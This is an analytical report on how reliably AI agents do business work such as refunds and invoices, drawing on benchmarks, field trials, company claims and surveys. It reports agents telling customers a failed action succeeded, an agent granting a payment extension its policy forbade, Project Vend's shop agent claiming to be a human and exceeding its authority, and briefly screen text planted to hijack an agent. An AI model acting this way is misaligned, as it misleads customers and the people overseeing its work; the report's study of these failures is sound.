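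Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two other benchmarks and found that two years of new releases had brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall score combines consistency, robustness and predictability, and it falls if an agent reaches the right result by a different route or at a different cost each time. The route might matter to an auditor but would not matter to many accounts departments. The study also dates from February, and the results for Opus 5 and Astra suggest that consistency of outcomes, at least, can improve quickly. However, one benchmark is not enough to show that the wider plateau in reliability has ended.

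### Why some kinds of work go better

The business domain affects the results almost as much as the choice of model:

| Domain | Average actions per task | Length of policy (words) | Average pass@1 of 14 models | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online retail | 4.4 | 945 | 58.81% | 80.71% | 82.24% |
| Travel bookings | 8.8 | 3,684 | 39.59% | 49.95% | 61.83% |
| Bank IT support | 6.7 | 3,392 | 37.41% | 70.62% | 41.35% |
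| Consultancy support | 5.8 | 1,747 | 36.21% | 66.19% | 51.63% |
| Car insurance | 4.7 | 2,471 | 33.18% | 65.80% | 50.80% |

Li and colleagues suggest that models do best in retail because they are more familiar with standard shopping procedures. Retail also has the shortest policy and the fewest actions per task. The number of actions cannot fully explain the results, since car insurance needs only slightly more and has the lowest average score. Small mistakes compound over long sequences, but a short task with a complicated rule can also be difficult.

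The best model also changes with the domain. Opus 5 has the highest overall pass@1, but it succeeds in only half of its attempts at travel bookings, compared with 68.12% for GPT-5.4. A hotel group that chose Opus 5 for its overall score would have picked the weaker of the two for its main business, at least by Thinkingbox's measure.

General tests of programming ability are even less helpful. Li and colleagues gave eight of the models a set of short coding problems, and each passed between 90% and 96% of attempts. On Thinkingbox, the same models scored between 19.31% and 66.50%. The coding problems don't require an agent to ask a customer questions, follow company policy or change linked records, so an agent can excel at them and still be no use for handling refunds.

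### Failed actions reported as done

Li and colleagues use software to sort the failed attempts into four types. On average across 14 models, 79.9% of these failures contain a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search from which the agent does not recover. In another 10.3%, the agent's change to a record goes through but is wrong. In 7.0%, the agent ends without properly resolving the user's request, and in 2.9% it looks things up but never makes the required change.

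These percentages describe symptoms more than causes. The software checks for tool errors first and gives each failed attempt only one label, so an attempt with both an unrecovered error and a wrong update counts as a tool failure. Errors of judgement are therefore probably more common than the 10.3% suggests. In car insurance, where the rules are complicated, almost 30% of failures are wrong updates even by this method.

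In the most worrying failures, the agent continues as if a failed action had worked. In one attempt, a recently promoted bank employee called Daniel asks for write access to an internal system. The agent confirms his role and sees that he has read-only access. It then tries to add the new access, but the tool returns an error because he already has an account there. The agent should have removed the old access, granted the new one and recorded the change in a support ticket. It does none of this and tells Daniel that it has updated his access.

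An invoice agent could do the same at the payment step. If the accounting system rejected a payment request because the order was closed, the agent might still tell the supplier the money was on its way, and the supplier would discover the mistake before the manufacturer did.

Other failures produce no error message. One customer asks an insurer for more time to pay. The agent finds that she has already had two extensions in the past year, which is the maximum. It writes "2 prior arrangements in 12 months" in the support ticket and grants a third. Another customer asks about a missing parcel that the carrier has marked as delivered. The agent finds the right ticket and gives a clear, polite summary, but fails to put the ticket on hold, which the policy also requires.

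Failed attempts can easily pass for finished work. Across 12 models, 80.88% of them ended normally after at least one action that changes records. In 67.24%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. A supervisor who read only the agent's closing message and a list of its actions would have little reason to reject most of them. Comparing the records showed that 77.61% of the failures included a wrong value and 43.30% included an unnecessary change.

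Software that stopped the agent whenever a tool returned an error would have caught Daniel's case, but it would also block correct work. Opus 5 averages 1.68 tool errors per attempt, and some of them are harmless. In one successful attempt by GPT-5.4, a customer asks to join a membership scheme, and the search for an existing membership returns an error because she has none. Checking the record after each important change would be more useful, although it would not have caught the third extension, because the insurer's system recorded exactly what the agent submitted.

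### Completed calls and completed jobs

In *EmailBench*, Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap between using tools and finishing work. The researchers, also at Microsoft, tested eight model configurations on 206 email and office scenarios, such as creating project folders and sorting messages into them or finding a meeting time. The best configuration, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5% of scenarios, even though 99.7% of its 1,170 tool calls had no observed failure.

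Technical faults can explain few of the agent's failures, because in 94.7% of the scenarios it made at least one call and none of its calls failed. A call can complete without error and still retrieve the wrong person's messages, or create a folder without moving the messages.

This looks inconsistent with Thinkingbox, where tool errors appear in most failures. The discrepancy arises partly because the two studies count errors differently. Singh and colleagues count individual calls, while Li and colleagues label whole attempts, so a single unrecovered error among ten calls is enough to label a Thinkingbox attempt as having a tool error. Li and colleagues also include searches that find nothing and requests that break a precondition, such as adding access for someone who already has an account.

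Results in EmailBench vary widely by task. Sonnet 4.5 passed 8 of 9 folder scenarios but only 2 of 12 that required calendar changes and 3 of 17 that required coordinating several steps. Its pass rate was 37.7% when a scenario involved one kind of record, such as messages, and 16.7% when it involved three.

Some other results cast doubt on the grading. Singh and colleagues recalculated the scores without 54 scenarios that appeared to need tools or mailboxes the agents did not have. Removing these scenarios should have raised the pass rate, but Sonnet 4.5's fell to 28.3% because it had passed 48.1% of them. Either the scenarios required less than their labels indicated, or the grading was lenient. Leniency is plausible because these scenarios more often relied entirely on a language model as judge, and an agent can pass a scenario with half the available marks if it meets every critical requirement.

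Singh and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so EmailBench gives a rough pass@1 and no information about consistency. They did not test Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

Scores are much higher on narrower tasks. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a conference next year, restricts each of its 420 tasks to one business function, such as finance or procurement. The paper comes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) and Alibaba, which sells AI models and cloud services. Across 124 combinations of model, agent software and tool interface, the share of tasks with both a correct answer and correct records ranges from 22.6% to 76.4%, with a median of 67.9%.

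OfficePrism tasks are harder when their steps depend on one another in more complex ways. The easiest tasks contain a single direct request. At the middle level, a later step needs the result of an earlier one. For example, an agent must find the head of the design department, find that person's main email account and switch on an out-of-office message. The hardest tasks include several elements, such as filtering, conditions and checks after a change. All 124 combinations tested did best on the easiest level, and 122 did better on the middle level than on the hardest.

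OfficePrism's finance and procurement tasks are the closest of these to the supplier invoice, but its higher scores may not show how reliably an agent would handle one. Matching an invoice against a purchase order and scheduling the payment may require coordination between the two functions, which Liu and colleagues leave out.

### Do the tests flatter agents or underrate them?

All of these tests use invented records, and τ-bench and Thinkingbox also use simulated customers. Critics can reasonably object in either direction.

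Some features make the tests easier than real work. The Thinkingbox customer is cooperative, sticks to one goal and, by Li and colleagues' design, doesn't misremember facts or lose patience. Li and colleagues also removed tasks with ambiguous goals and kept only those with a single correct final state. Thinkingbox therefore excludes cases with two defensible outcomes, which an accounts department may face when a supplier disputes a charge. In 477 of the 507 tasks, the score doesn't depend on what the agent tells the customer, so an agent that issued the right refund but announced the wrong amount would pass. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can similarly pass a τ-bench task after returning an item without the customer's explicit consent.

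Other features of the tests may make agents look worse than they are. When a test accepts only one result, an attempt can fail because of a support ticket's status even if the customer got everything they needed. In the missing parcel case, for example, a manager might have excused the missing "hold". Li and colleagues also count system faults as failures and use the same general instructions for every model, so a firm that had spent months adapting an agent to its own refunds could get better results.

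Opus 5 never passed 106 of the tasks, and some of those tasks may be faulty. But at least 75 of them can be passed under the same grading, because Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 of the tasks at least once. Opus 5 may misunderstand the policies in these tasks in the same way each time, or it may interpret them in a reasonable way that the required result does not allow. The counts are consistent with both explanations. The difference matters to a firm because clearer wording could fix the second problem.

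The simulated customers also make mistakes. Li and colleagues had two language models examine 19,390 customer replies, and the models flagged 6.33% as containing an unsupported or contradictory claim that could affect the task. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of flagged replies, so the true rate is probably lower. The two reviewing models flagged 1.71% of customer replies in conversations with Opus 5 and 10.35% in conversations with GPT-5.4. Some of GPT-5.4's inconsistency may therefore come from the customers it was talking to, though nobody has verified the rates for individual models.

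Li and colleagues modelled their 507 tasks on confidential records of real support cases but do not claim that the tasks represent business work in general, so the absolute scores are poor predictions for any particular firm. The difference between passing once and passing every time is more likely to carry over to a firm's own work, because all 20 attempts at a task are graded the same way. A flaw in a task usually affects all 20 alike, so it cannot easily explain why Kimi-K3 passed some attempts and failed others on 408 of the 507 tasks.

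## Reliability in live business use

A firm that wants to know how an agent will handle the firm's refunds or invoices needs evidence from live work, where nobody has prepared the correct answers in advance. Good evidence would cover every task the agent started, including those it abandoned or passed to a person. It would also need a definition of a correct result, a check by someone who isn't selling the agent, and enough time for later problems to appear, such as a supplier's complaint about a missing payment.

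The available evidence falls into four kinds, listed here from strongest to weakest:

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised field trial | Whether results are better with the agent than without it | Mistakes that don't affect the measured result |
| Audited log | How often the agent fails on the work it receives | How people would have done on the same work |
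| Company statement | That a firm uses the agent, and roughly how much work it does | Unfavourable measures, and the method behind favourable ones |
| Survey | What managers remember and are willing to report | Whether they are right |

A randomised trial ranks first because chance decides which cases go to the agent, so nobody can give it the easy ones. An audited log is a record of the agent's actions that an outside reviewer has checked against what happened in the firm's systems. A complete log could be more useful than a trial for measuring how often an agent makes mistakes, because an agent can improve the average result and still make an occasional serious error. But firms have little reason to publish a record of their own mistakes, especially one full of customer data, and the public accounts of the deployments below don't include one.

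Company statements rank above surveys as evidence, even though companies have an interest in sounding successful. A statement concerns one identifiable system, so employees, customers or regulators can dispute it.

### A trial of AI interviewers

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested an agent that interviews job applicants by voice. Their partner, PSG Global Solutions, was recruiting for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The agent was PSG's own product, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). On the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Are AI Interviews Better?*, Jabarian said that PSG is part of the outsourcing company Teleperformance and recruits for Teleperformance's clients. PSG therefore stood to gain from a good result, but random assignment prevented it from sending the agent the best applicants.

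The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a hiring experiment with 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. Applicants were randomly assigned to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed the interviews and a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. The main results compare the 53,660 applications assigned directly to one type of interviewer. They exclude the group given a choice, because people who choose an AI interviewer may differ from those who avoid one.

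In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received offers, compared with 8.7% in the human group, according to Fortune (2025). This is a 12% increase, or about one extra offer for every 97 applicants. The abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), also reports 18% more job starts and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted that the agent would do worse.

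Job starts and 30-day retention rose by almost the same proportion, so people hired after an AI interview were about as likely to last a month as those hired after a human one. This makes it less likely that offers increased merely because the agent made weak applicants sound better. However, a month is a short time, and retention does not measure how well people do the job.

In the trial, the agent also had technical problems in 7% of interviews, and about 5% of applicants hung up when they realised they were talking to AI. The main comparison includes everyone assigned to the agent, so it counts these cases against the agent, which still came out ahead. That is a good result for the employer, but it doesn't help an applicant whose interview broke off. The same rate of technical problems would cause serious trouble in an agent that schedules payments.

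Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, so the total time saved was less than the time saved on interviewing.

Offers, starts and retention don't show how often the agent told an applicant something untrue about the pay or the shifts. The agent also had little autonomy, because it collected answers and a recruiter made the decision. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), the newer version of the paper, describes such agents as "information-collection technologies". The trial is strong evidence for using an agent to conduct similar interviews when people make the decisions, but weak evidence about an agent that changes supplier records.

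In a more recent field experiment, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned over 3,000 job applicants to different interview formats. In the automated formats, applicants recorded their answers without an interviewer. The experiment is therefore about recorded interviews and how to assess them, and provides little evidence about agents that have to respond to a person.

### Project Vend, a shop run by an agent

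Project Vend gave an agent much more to do but had no comparison group. Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to maintain the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy, according to Anthropic's report on the first phase.

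Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which covers the project's second phase, reports that in the first phase the agent lost money over time and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The agent also quoted low prices and optimistic delivery times without checking either, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and rewrote the instructions. The agent also got new tools, including a customer database, a browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. The agent could not make payments itself, so a person confirmed every purchase. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

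Anthropic believes one of the most effective changes was making the agent follow a procedure. Before answering a request for a new product, it had to research the price and delivery time. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the procedure, because the models, tools and instructions changed over the same period. The customers, who were Anthropic's employees, had also started to tire of pressing the agent for discounts, which would have improved the shop's results even without the procedure.

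Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, called Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money despite its chief executive.

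The two agents used the same model and shared many of its blind spots, so the second was a poor check on the first. The second agent also got figures wrong. One of its messages gives revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which should be $12,350.80.

Some of the remaining errors involved law and authority rather than arithmetic. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee as a security officer. It had no authority to employ anyone, and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage.

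In each case a colleague noticed and intervened, and Anthropic says the agents needed "a great deal of human support". Its report doesn't give the hours this took or the share of orders that went wrong, so the profits don't show how reliable the agents were on their own. Anthropic sells the models and has more to gain from reporting the improvement than from reporting failures like the onion contract, so its account of the failures is more convincing. The failures were also easier to find than in most workplaces, because many customers were looking for them.

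### What companies say about their own agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the best-known claims about a customer-service agent. Its assistant uses OpenAI's models and handles matters such as refunds and returns. In February 2024, after a month of live use, Klarna announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. The company also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. OpenAI published the same figures. Both companies had an interest in good results, OpenAI as the supplier and Klarna because, according to Fortune (2024), it was considering a stock market flotation.

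Most of these figures measure volume or speed, and even the volume is hard to interpret. If each of the 2.3 million conversations had taken 11 minutes of one employee's undivided time, the work would have required about 2,600 full-time staff, not 700. The 11 minutes may include waiting, and an employee can manage several chats at once, which could explain the gap. But without Klarna's method, nobody outside the company can check the figure of 700.

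The comparison between the assistant and human staff has a different problem, because the chats weren't assigned at random. The third that the assistant didn't handle may well have been harder. If so, staff would also have handled the assistant's chats faster than their own, and equal satisfaction could even mean that the assistant did worse than staff would have on the same requests.

The fall in repeat inquiries comes closest to measuring reliability, because a customer whose refund fails will often contact the company again. However, some customers give up, and a customer who gains from a wrong refund may never complain. The published figures don't include the share of refunds that were correct.

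In 2025 Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept its AI assistant, so the change was a correction to how much work the company gave to AI. The 2024 figures could all have been accurate, because an assistant can answer most chats quickly while the company has too few people to handle the rest.

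Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a similar staffing mistake, but more of the dispute took place in public. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bot sorts incoming calls, as Crozier (2025) explains in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. The Finance Sector Union disagreed, saying in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that call volumes were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

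The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed its decision. The bank told reporters that its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". According to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which cites the Australian Financial Review, the bank also admitted that workloads had increased. This admission is stronger evidence than the union's own account, because the union had jobs to protect.

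The evidence doesn't establish that the bot failed at customer service, although people often cite the reversal as an example of AI doing so. The bot may have removed 2,000 calls a week while other causes added more than that, or it may have misdirected callers who then rang again. The first would suggest that the bot was reliable and the second that it wasn't, but total call volume doesn't show which happened. The bank could have found out by sending a random share of callers straight to staff for a few weeks and comparing the share of each group that called back.

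What the case does establish is that the bank was ready to cut jobs before it knew how much work the bot had removed.

### Rollbacks and governance

Surveys cover many more firms, in much less detail. In January 2026, Sinch, which sells messaging and voice services to businesses, surveyed 2,527 senior managers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), an independent panel company recruited them in ten countries, and all were responsible for AI in customer communications. The main finding, in Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), is that 74% of the organisations with a live agent had shut one down or rolled it back to an earlier version or arrangement. The figure was 81% among organisations that described their guardrails as fully mature.

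The survey asked whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". A firm that withdrew one of its 30 agents for an afternoon would answer yes, and so would a firm that permanently abandoned its only agent. The 74% is therefore a share of firms, although Sinch's *The real cost of governance failures* (2026) describes the equivalent figure for retail firms as a share of agents. The 74% also does not measure how often agents fail, because a rollback happens only when someone notices a problem and decides to act.

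The reason respondents gave was exposure of personal or customer data in 31% of cases, false statements or risk to the brand in 22%, and an inability to trace what had happened in 16%. Another copy of Sinch's chapter gives slightly different shares, to one decimal place. Those shares are exactly what 101 respondents would produce, so they may come from a single country or some other subgroup. In both versions the total is close to 74%.

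Sinch believes that better-governed firms report more rollbacks because their monitoring finds failures that other firms miss. This is plausible, but at least four other explanations would produce the same pattern:

| Explanation for the 81% | Relevant evidence in the survey | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Better monitoring finds more failures | 77% of technical leaders report a rollback, compared with 69% of business leaders | Planting known errors and counting how many each firm finds |
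| Firms with mature guardrails have more agents | In financial services, they are further along in deployment | Comparing rollbacks per agent per month |
| Firms build guardrails after a rollback | The question has no time limit | Asking for the dates of both |
| Stricter firms withdraw agents for smaller faults | The published answers don't separate minor faults from serious ones | Recording the harm and the length of each withdrawal |
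| The groups contain different countries | Rates range from 63% in North America to 83% in the Asia-Pacific region | Comparing firms within the same country |

The number of agents could account for the whole difference, even if firms with more agents are no better at noticing failures. If each agent independently has a 36% chance of ever being rolled back, a firm with three agents has a 74% chance of at least one rollback, and a firm with four has an 83% chance.

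Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports a gap between technical and business leaders. This gives the monitoring explanation some support, because it suggests that people further from the system don't hear about every rollback. But not hearing about a rollback is different from failing to detect the error behind it. The results by industry are evidence against the monitoring explanation. Technology firms have the lowest rate, at 66%, and if monitoring were the main influence, they would have to be among the worst at monitoring their own software.

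Sinch may still be right that some firms report no rollbacks because they cannot see their failures. The survey doesn't show how many, so a buyer shouldn't treat a rollback as a sign of good governance, or the absence of one as a sign of bad governance.

Sinch's commercial interest is clearest in its claim that satisfaction with communications infrastructure, which it sells, predicts success better than anything else it measured. Its evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between that satisfaction and confidence in deploying AI, the strongest of 4,656 pairs of variables. But confidence is a poor measure of success here, because Sinch also reports that 75% of the confident organisations with live agents had experienced a rollback. The correlation may also arise because managers who are pleased with one part of their company's technology tend to be pleased with the rest.

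### The claim that 95% of pilots bring no return

An even more widely quoted figure comes from Project NANDA, an initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) states that 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI. Estrada (2025) reported this in *MIT report*, under the headline that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing.

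The underlying chart supports neither version. It shows that 60% of organisations had investigated AI tools built for a specific task or embedded in a firm's systems, 20% had piloted them and 5% had successfully implemented them. Most of the remaining 95% had never run a pilot. Among all organisations that had run one, the success rate was 25%. For general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, 50% of organisations had run pilots and 40% had implemented them, a much higher success rate.

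Part of the confusion comes from the report, which applies the 5% in different places to pilots, organisations and tools that reached production. The numbers are also small. Challapally and colleagues interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, and if the chart refers to these, about ten had piloted an embedded tool and about three had succeeded. They call the figures only "directionally accurate" and note that definitions of success may differ between organisations.

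Challapally and colleagues also change their definition of successful implementation. In the note to the chart, a tool counts as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The appendix requires deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable indicators, and says that returns were measured six months after the pilot. Under the first definition, a tool counts as a failure if no interviewee reported such an effect. The second could exclude a tool that takes a year to pay for itself, as they acknowledge.

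Project NANDA has a stake in the conclusion, since it develops infrastructure for networks of agents. The report attributes the failures mainly to tools that don't learn or remember, recommends systems that do, and names NANDA as part of the early infrastructure for them. Its warning that the time to act is "rapidly narrowing" sounds more like marketing than a research finding.

Even an accurate figure for returns would be a poor measure of reliability. Suppose an agent enters 400 invoices a month without a mistake and saves a clerk five minutes on each, or about 33 hours a month. If the firm pays the same salary and nobody uses those hours to bring in money, the accounts will show no return, and a loss after the licence fee. A procurement executive in the report describes a similar difficulty, asking how to justify a tool that makes a team faster without affecting revenue or measurable costs.

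An unreliable agent can also be profitable. Some organisations in the study reported saving $2 million to $10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts for customer service and document processing. Savings of that size could pay for many mistakes, particularly if customers bear most of the cost.

The study offers some evidence about reliability, since concern about output quality was the second most common barrier to wider use, after people's unwillingness to adopt new tools. One lawyer's firm spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but she preferred ChatGPT for drafting because the tool's summaries were rigid. She also complained that ChatGPT repeats its mistakes and doesn't learn from her edits. Only her complaint about ChatGPT concerns reliability, because the firm's tool would count as a failed investment even if all its summaries had been accurate.

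### Failures that leave no record

All of these sources miss some failures, often for reasons related to the failures themselves. Sinch excluded organisations that neither used AI in customer communications nor planned to, so its survey would have missed a firm that had shut down its only agent and given up on the idea. The true share of firms with a rollback could therefore be higher than 74%. Challapally and colleagues warn that organisations willing to discuss their difficulties may be more experimental or more cautious than the rest.

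Firms also choose when to publish. Suppose 100 firms introduce agents that on average have no effect on customer satisfaction. Satisfaction will still rise at some of them in the first month by chance, and if only those firms announce their results, every published result will be an improvement. Klarna published after one month, when its figures were good. Commonwealth Bank could not choose the timing because the union was already contesting its account.

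Accuracy measured after human correction overstates an agent's reliability. Suppose an agent enters 1,000 invoices and makes mistakes on 80, and a clerk corrects 72 of them before posting. The accounts then contain 8 wrong entries, so the process is 99.2% accurate. A manager who credits the agent with that figure may decide that the clerk is unnecessary, but without the clerk, all 80 wrong entries would be posted.

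The bank's customers may have seen something similar. If overtime and team leaders kept the phones answered, customers could not have told from waiting times alone that the bank was short of staff. Thinkingbox avoids this problem because nobody repairs the agent's work before the software grades it. In a live business someone usually does, often as part of their job.

A firm can measure an agent's own error rate by saving each entry before anyone edits it and having someone check a random sample against the original documents. Counting only the corrections clerks make would miss the errors they overlook. Many accounts departments will not have even that count, because a clerk who notices a wrong total usually types over it without recording the error.

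## Mistakes in reading screens, documents and speech

When a clerk types over a wrong total, the correction doesn't show what kind of mistake the agent made. In a perception error, the agent takes in the wrong facts, for example by reading 1,830 on an invoice as 1,380. In a reasoning error, it draws the wrong conclusion from the right facts. The Thinkingbox agent that granted a customer a third payment extension made a reasoning error, because it had correctly noted that she had already received the maximum of two.

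A simple test is to give the agent the correct facts as typed text and run the task again. If it now succeeds, it probably misread or misheard the original. A sharper scan or a comparison with another record may help, but a clearer payment policy won't.

An agent can also read every character on an invoice correctly and still report the print date as the issue date. *OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates misinterpretations of text from failures to recognise it. It makes sense to count both as perception errors, because in both cases every later step starts from a false date or amount.

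### From a scanned page to named fields

An agent can read a scanned page directly with a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. Alternatively, a separate program converts the scan into text by optical character recognition (OCR), and a language model reads the text. In both cases, the model then puts what it has read into named fields, such as supplier, order number and total.

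Errors can occur at each stage. The scan may be blurred or missing its second page. The model can confuse similar characters, such as 5 and S, when it reads the scan. When it fills in the fields, it can enter the pre-tax amount as the total or invent a value for a blank box.

A separate OCR step reduces some of these faults but increases others. Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at the software company SAP, tested models on real supply chain and finance documents. Compared with models given only OCR text, models given only the page image made more text recognition mistakes but fewer mistakes overall, perhaps because an image preserves the layout. The models in this study are now old.

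*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 more recent systems on 370 business documents, including scans and handwritten forms. Each system received a document and a list of fields to fill in. The main score, F1, combines the share of returned values that are correct with the share of expected values that the system found. LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, made by the researchers' employer, LlamaIndex, came first with 95.6%. The programming agent Codex, using the model GPT-5.5, scored 93.6% at more than three times the cost per page.

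The answer key is another reason for caution, because for many of the real documents the researchers accepted a value if several extraction systems agreed on it. A misreading that all of those systems shared would therefore count as correct. People checked the fields one by one in only 169 scanned forms.

Many systems did much worse on long documents and very large tables, mostly because they left out whole records. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages, 27.9% on those of more than 50 pages, and 1.5% on those with tables of more than a thousand rows. A firm would notice records missing from a supplier's annual statement only if it counted the lines.

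A one-page invoice avoids that problem, but even a high score can leave many invoices with a mistake. The leading product scored 96.6% on short documents. If each invoice had ten fields and the product had a 96.6% chance of reading each one correctly, independent of the others, about 29% of invoices would contain at least one error. Real errors probably cluster on bad scans, which would lower that share.

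To check a value quickly, a clerk needs to know where on the page it came from. The best system scored 84.9% for giving a correct value with the correct page, but only 46.4% for marking the exact place. The general models and programming agents gave no locations by default, so a clerk would have to search for each value.

An average score can also hide poor performance on one field. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested eleven systems on 750 synthetic cheques at the insurer John Hancock and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did especially badly on dates.

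### Finding facts in workplace files

Agents at work often have to find the relevant facts across many files before they can fill in anything. In *EnterpriseClawBench*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 852 tasks from real sessions in which employees of an AI start-up had asked an agent for spreadsheets, slides, web pages and other files. On the 120 tasks that people audited, the best of 32 combinations of model and agent software, Codex with GPT-5.5, scored 0.663. This score is a quality rating based on fixed rules and a language model's judgement, so it doesn't mean that the agent completed 66% of the tasks.

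The agents generally did better on clear communication than on accuracy. The researchers inspected the work and found that agents often missed key information in large files, or found it and lost it later in the task. Only missing the information is a perception error, but a manager reading the finished report would see the same gap in both cases.

The language model that graded the work also had trouble with images. Its scores for 24 text results followed human ratings fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.79. For 24 visual results the correlation was −0.26, which in a sample this small is consistent with no relationship. The researchers haven't released the tasks, which contain confidential material, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

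### A total of 1,830 read as 1,380

Suppose the scanned invoice for pump parts lists three items at 900, 600 and 330, for a total of 1,830, which matches the purchase order. The agent misreads the total as 1,380. A check on the field's format doesn't catch the error because 1,380 is also an ordinary amount.

| Check | Does it catch the error? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the total with the purchase order | Yes | 1,380 is about 25% below the order |
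| Add up the invoice lines | Yes, if the agent read the lines correctly | They come to 1,830 |
| Have a different model read the scan | Probably | The same smudge could mislead both |
| Have the same model read it again | Sometimes | It may make the same mistake every time |
| Ask the model how confident it is | Not dependably | It can be equally confident in a wrong figure |
| Read the agent's summary | No | A summary with 1,380 in it is just as fluent |

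The purchase order is the best of these checks because the manufacturer wrote it before the invoice arrived, so a bad scan of the invoice cannot affect it. But if the firm blocks only invoices that exceed the order, 1,380 goes through, perhaps as a partial delivery. If it accepts differences of up to 2%, it would also miss a smaller misreading, such as 1,850.

Adding up the lines works even without a purchase order, but the agent must extract the figures separately, because altering a line to make the sum fit would hide the error. The size of the gap can also help a clerk find the cause. The difference here is 450, which is divisible by nine, as is any difference caused by swapping two digits.

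A model's stated confidence is much weaker evidence. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, studied this at the Singaporean bank OCBC, using two models and three public collections of documents. When they compared a random correct value with a random wrong one, the correct value had the higher confidence between 55% and 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In one case, a model assigned 94% confidence to an issue date that was actually the time of printing.

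Asking each model five times and counting how often its answers agreed was no better overall. Repetition exposes random errors, but many of the errors were systematic, so the model gave the same wrong value each time. Asking a model to check its own work has a similar weakness. In a test in *VERDICT* (2026), a model judged whether each value it had extracted was correct. Its judgments were right for 69.1% of fields, compared with 60.0% for always giving the more common answer.

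Jin and colleagues got much better results by combining evidence, including image sharpness, each field's usual position, arithmetic and a second model. On real invoices, their method could approve 49.4% of fields automatically with errors in at most 10% of those approved. With a limit of 5%, it could approve 28.1%. Even the stricter limit would be too loose for payments, because it allows up to one approved field in twenty to be wrong.

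Fluent wording is not evidence of a correct reading either. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with traditional OCR on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When the researchers altered characters on the page, every vision-language model strayed further from the displayed text than the traditional systems did. Invoices are very different from these editions, but the same tendency could lead a model to replace an unusual figure with a more familiar one.

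The checks on the total don't verify the new bank details on the same scan. Many international account numbers contain check digits, which expose most misreadings, but a fraudster's valid account number would pass that test.

### Operating software through screenshots

An agent can also use software through its screens, as an employee does. It repeats a short cycle:

| Step | What happens | Typical fault |
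|---|---|---|
| 1. Capture the screen | Software takes a screenshot | A warning appears and disappears between screenshots |
| 2. Read it | The model interprets the image | It misreads a figure or a label |
| 3. Locate a control | The model gives the position of a button or field | It picks the wrong control, or misses the right one by a few pixels |
| 4. Click or type | Software carries out the action at that position | The screen has changed, so the click lands on something else |
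| 5. Capture again | Software takes a new screenshot | The page hasn't finished loading, so the agent repeats the action |

A small error in step 3 can matter as much as a misunderstanding. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a phone agent that can identify the right control and still fail because it gets the control's position slightly wrong. In a list of suppliers, a click one row too low opens another company's record. A screenshot can also contain planted text that the agent obeys, which is more a security problem than a reading error.

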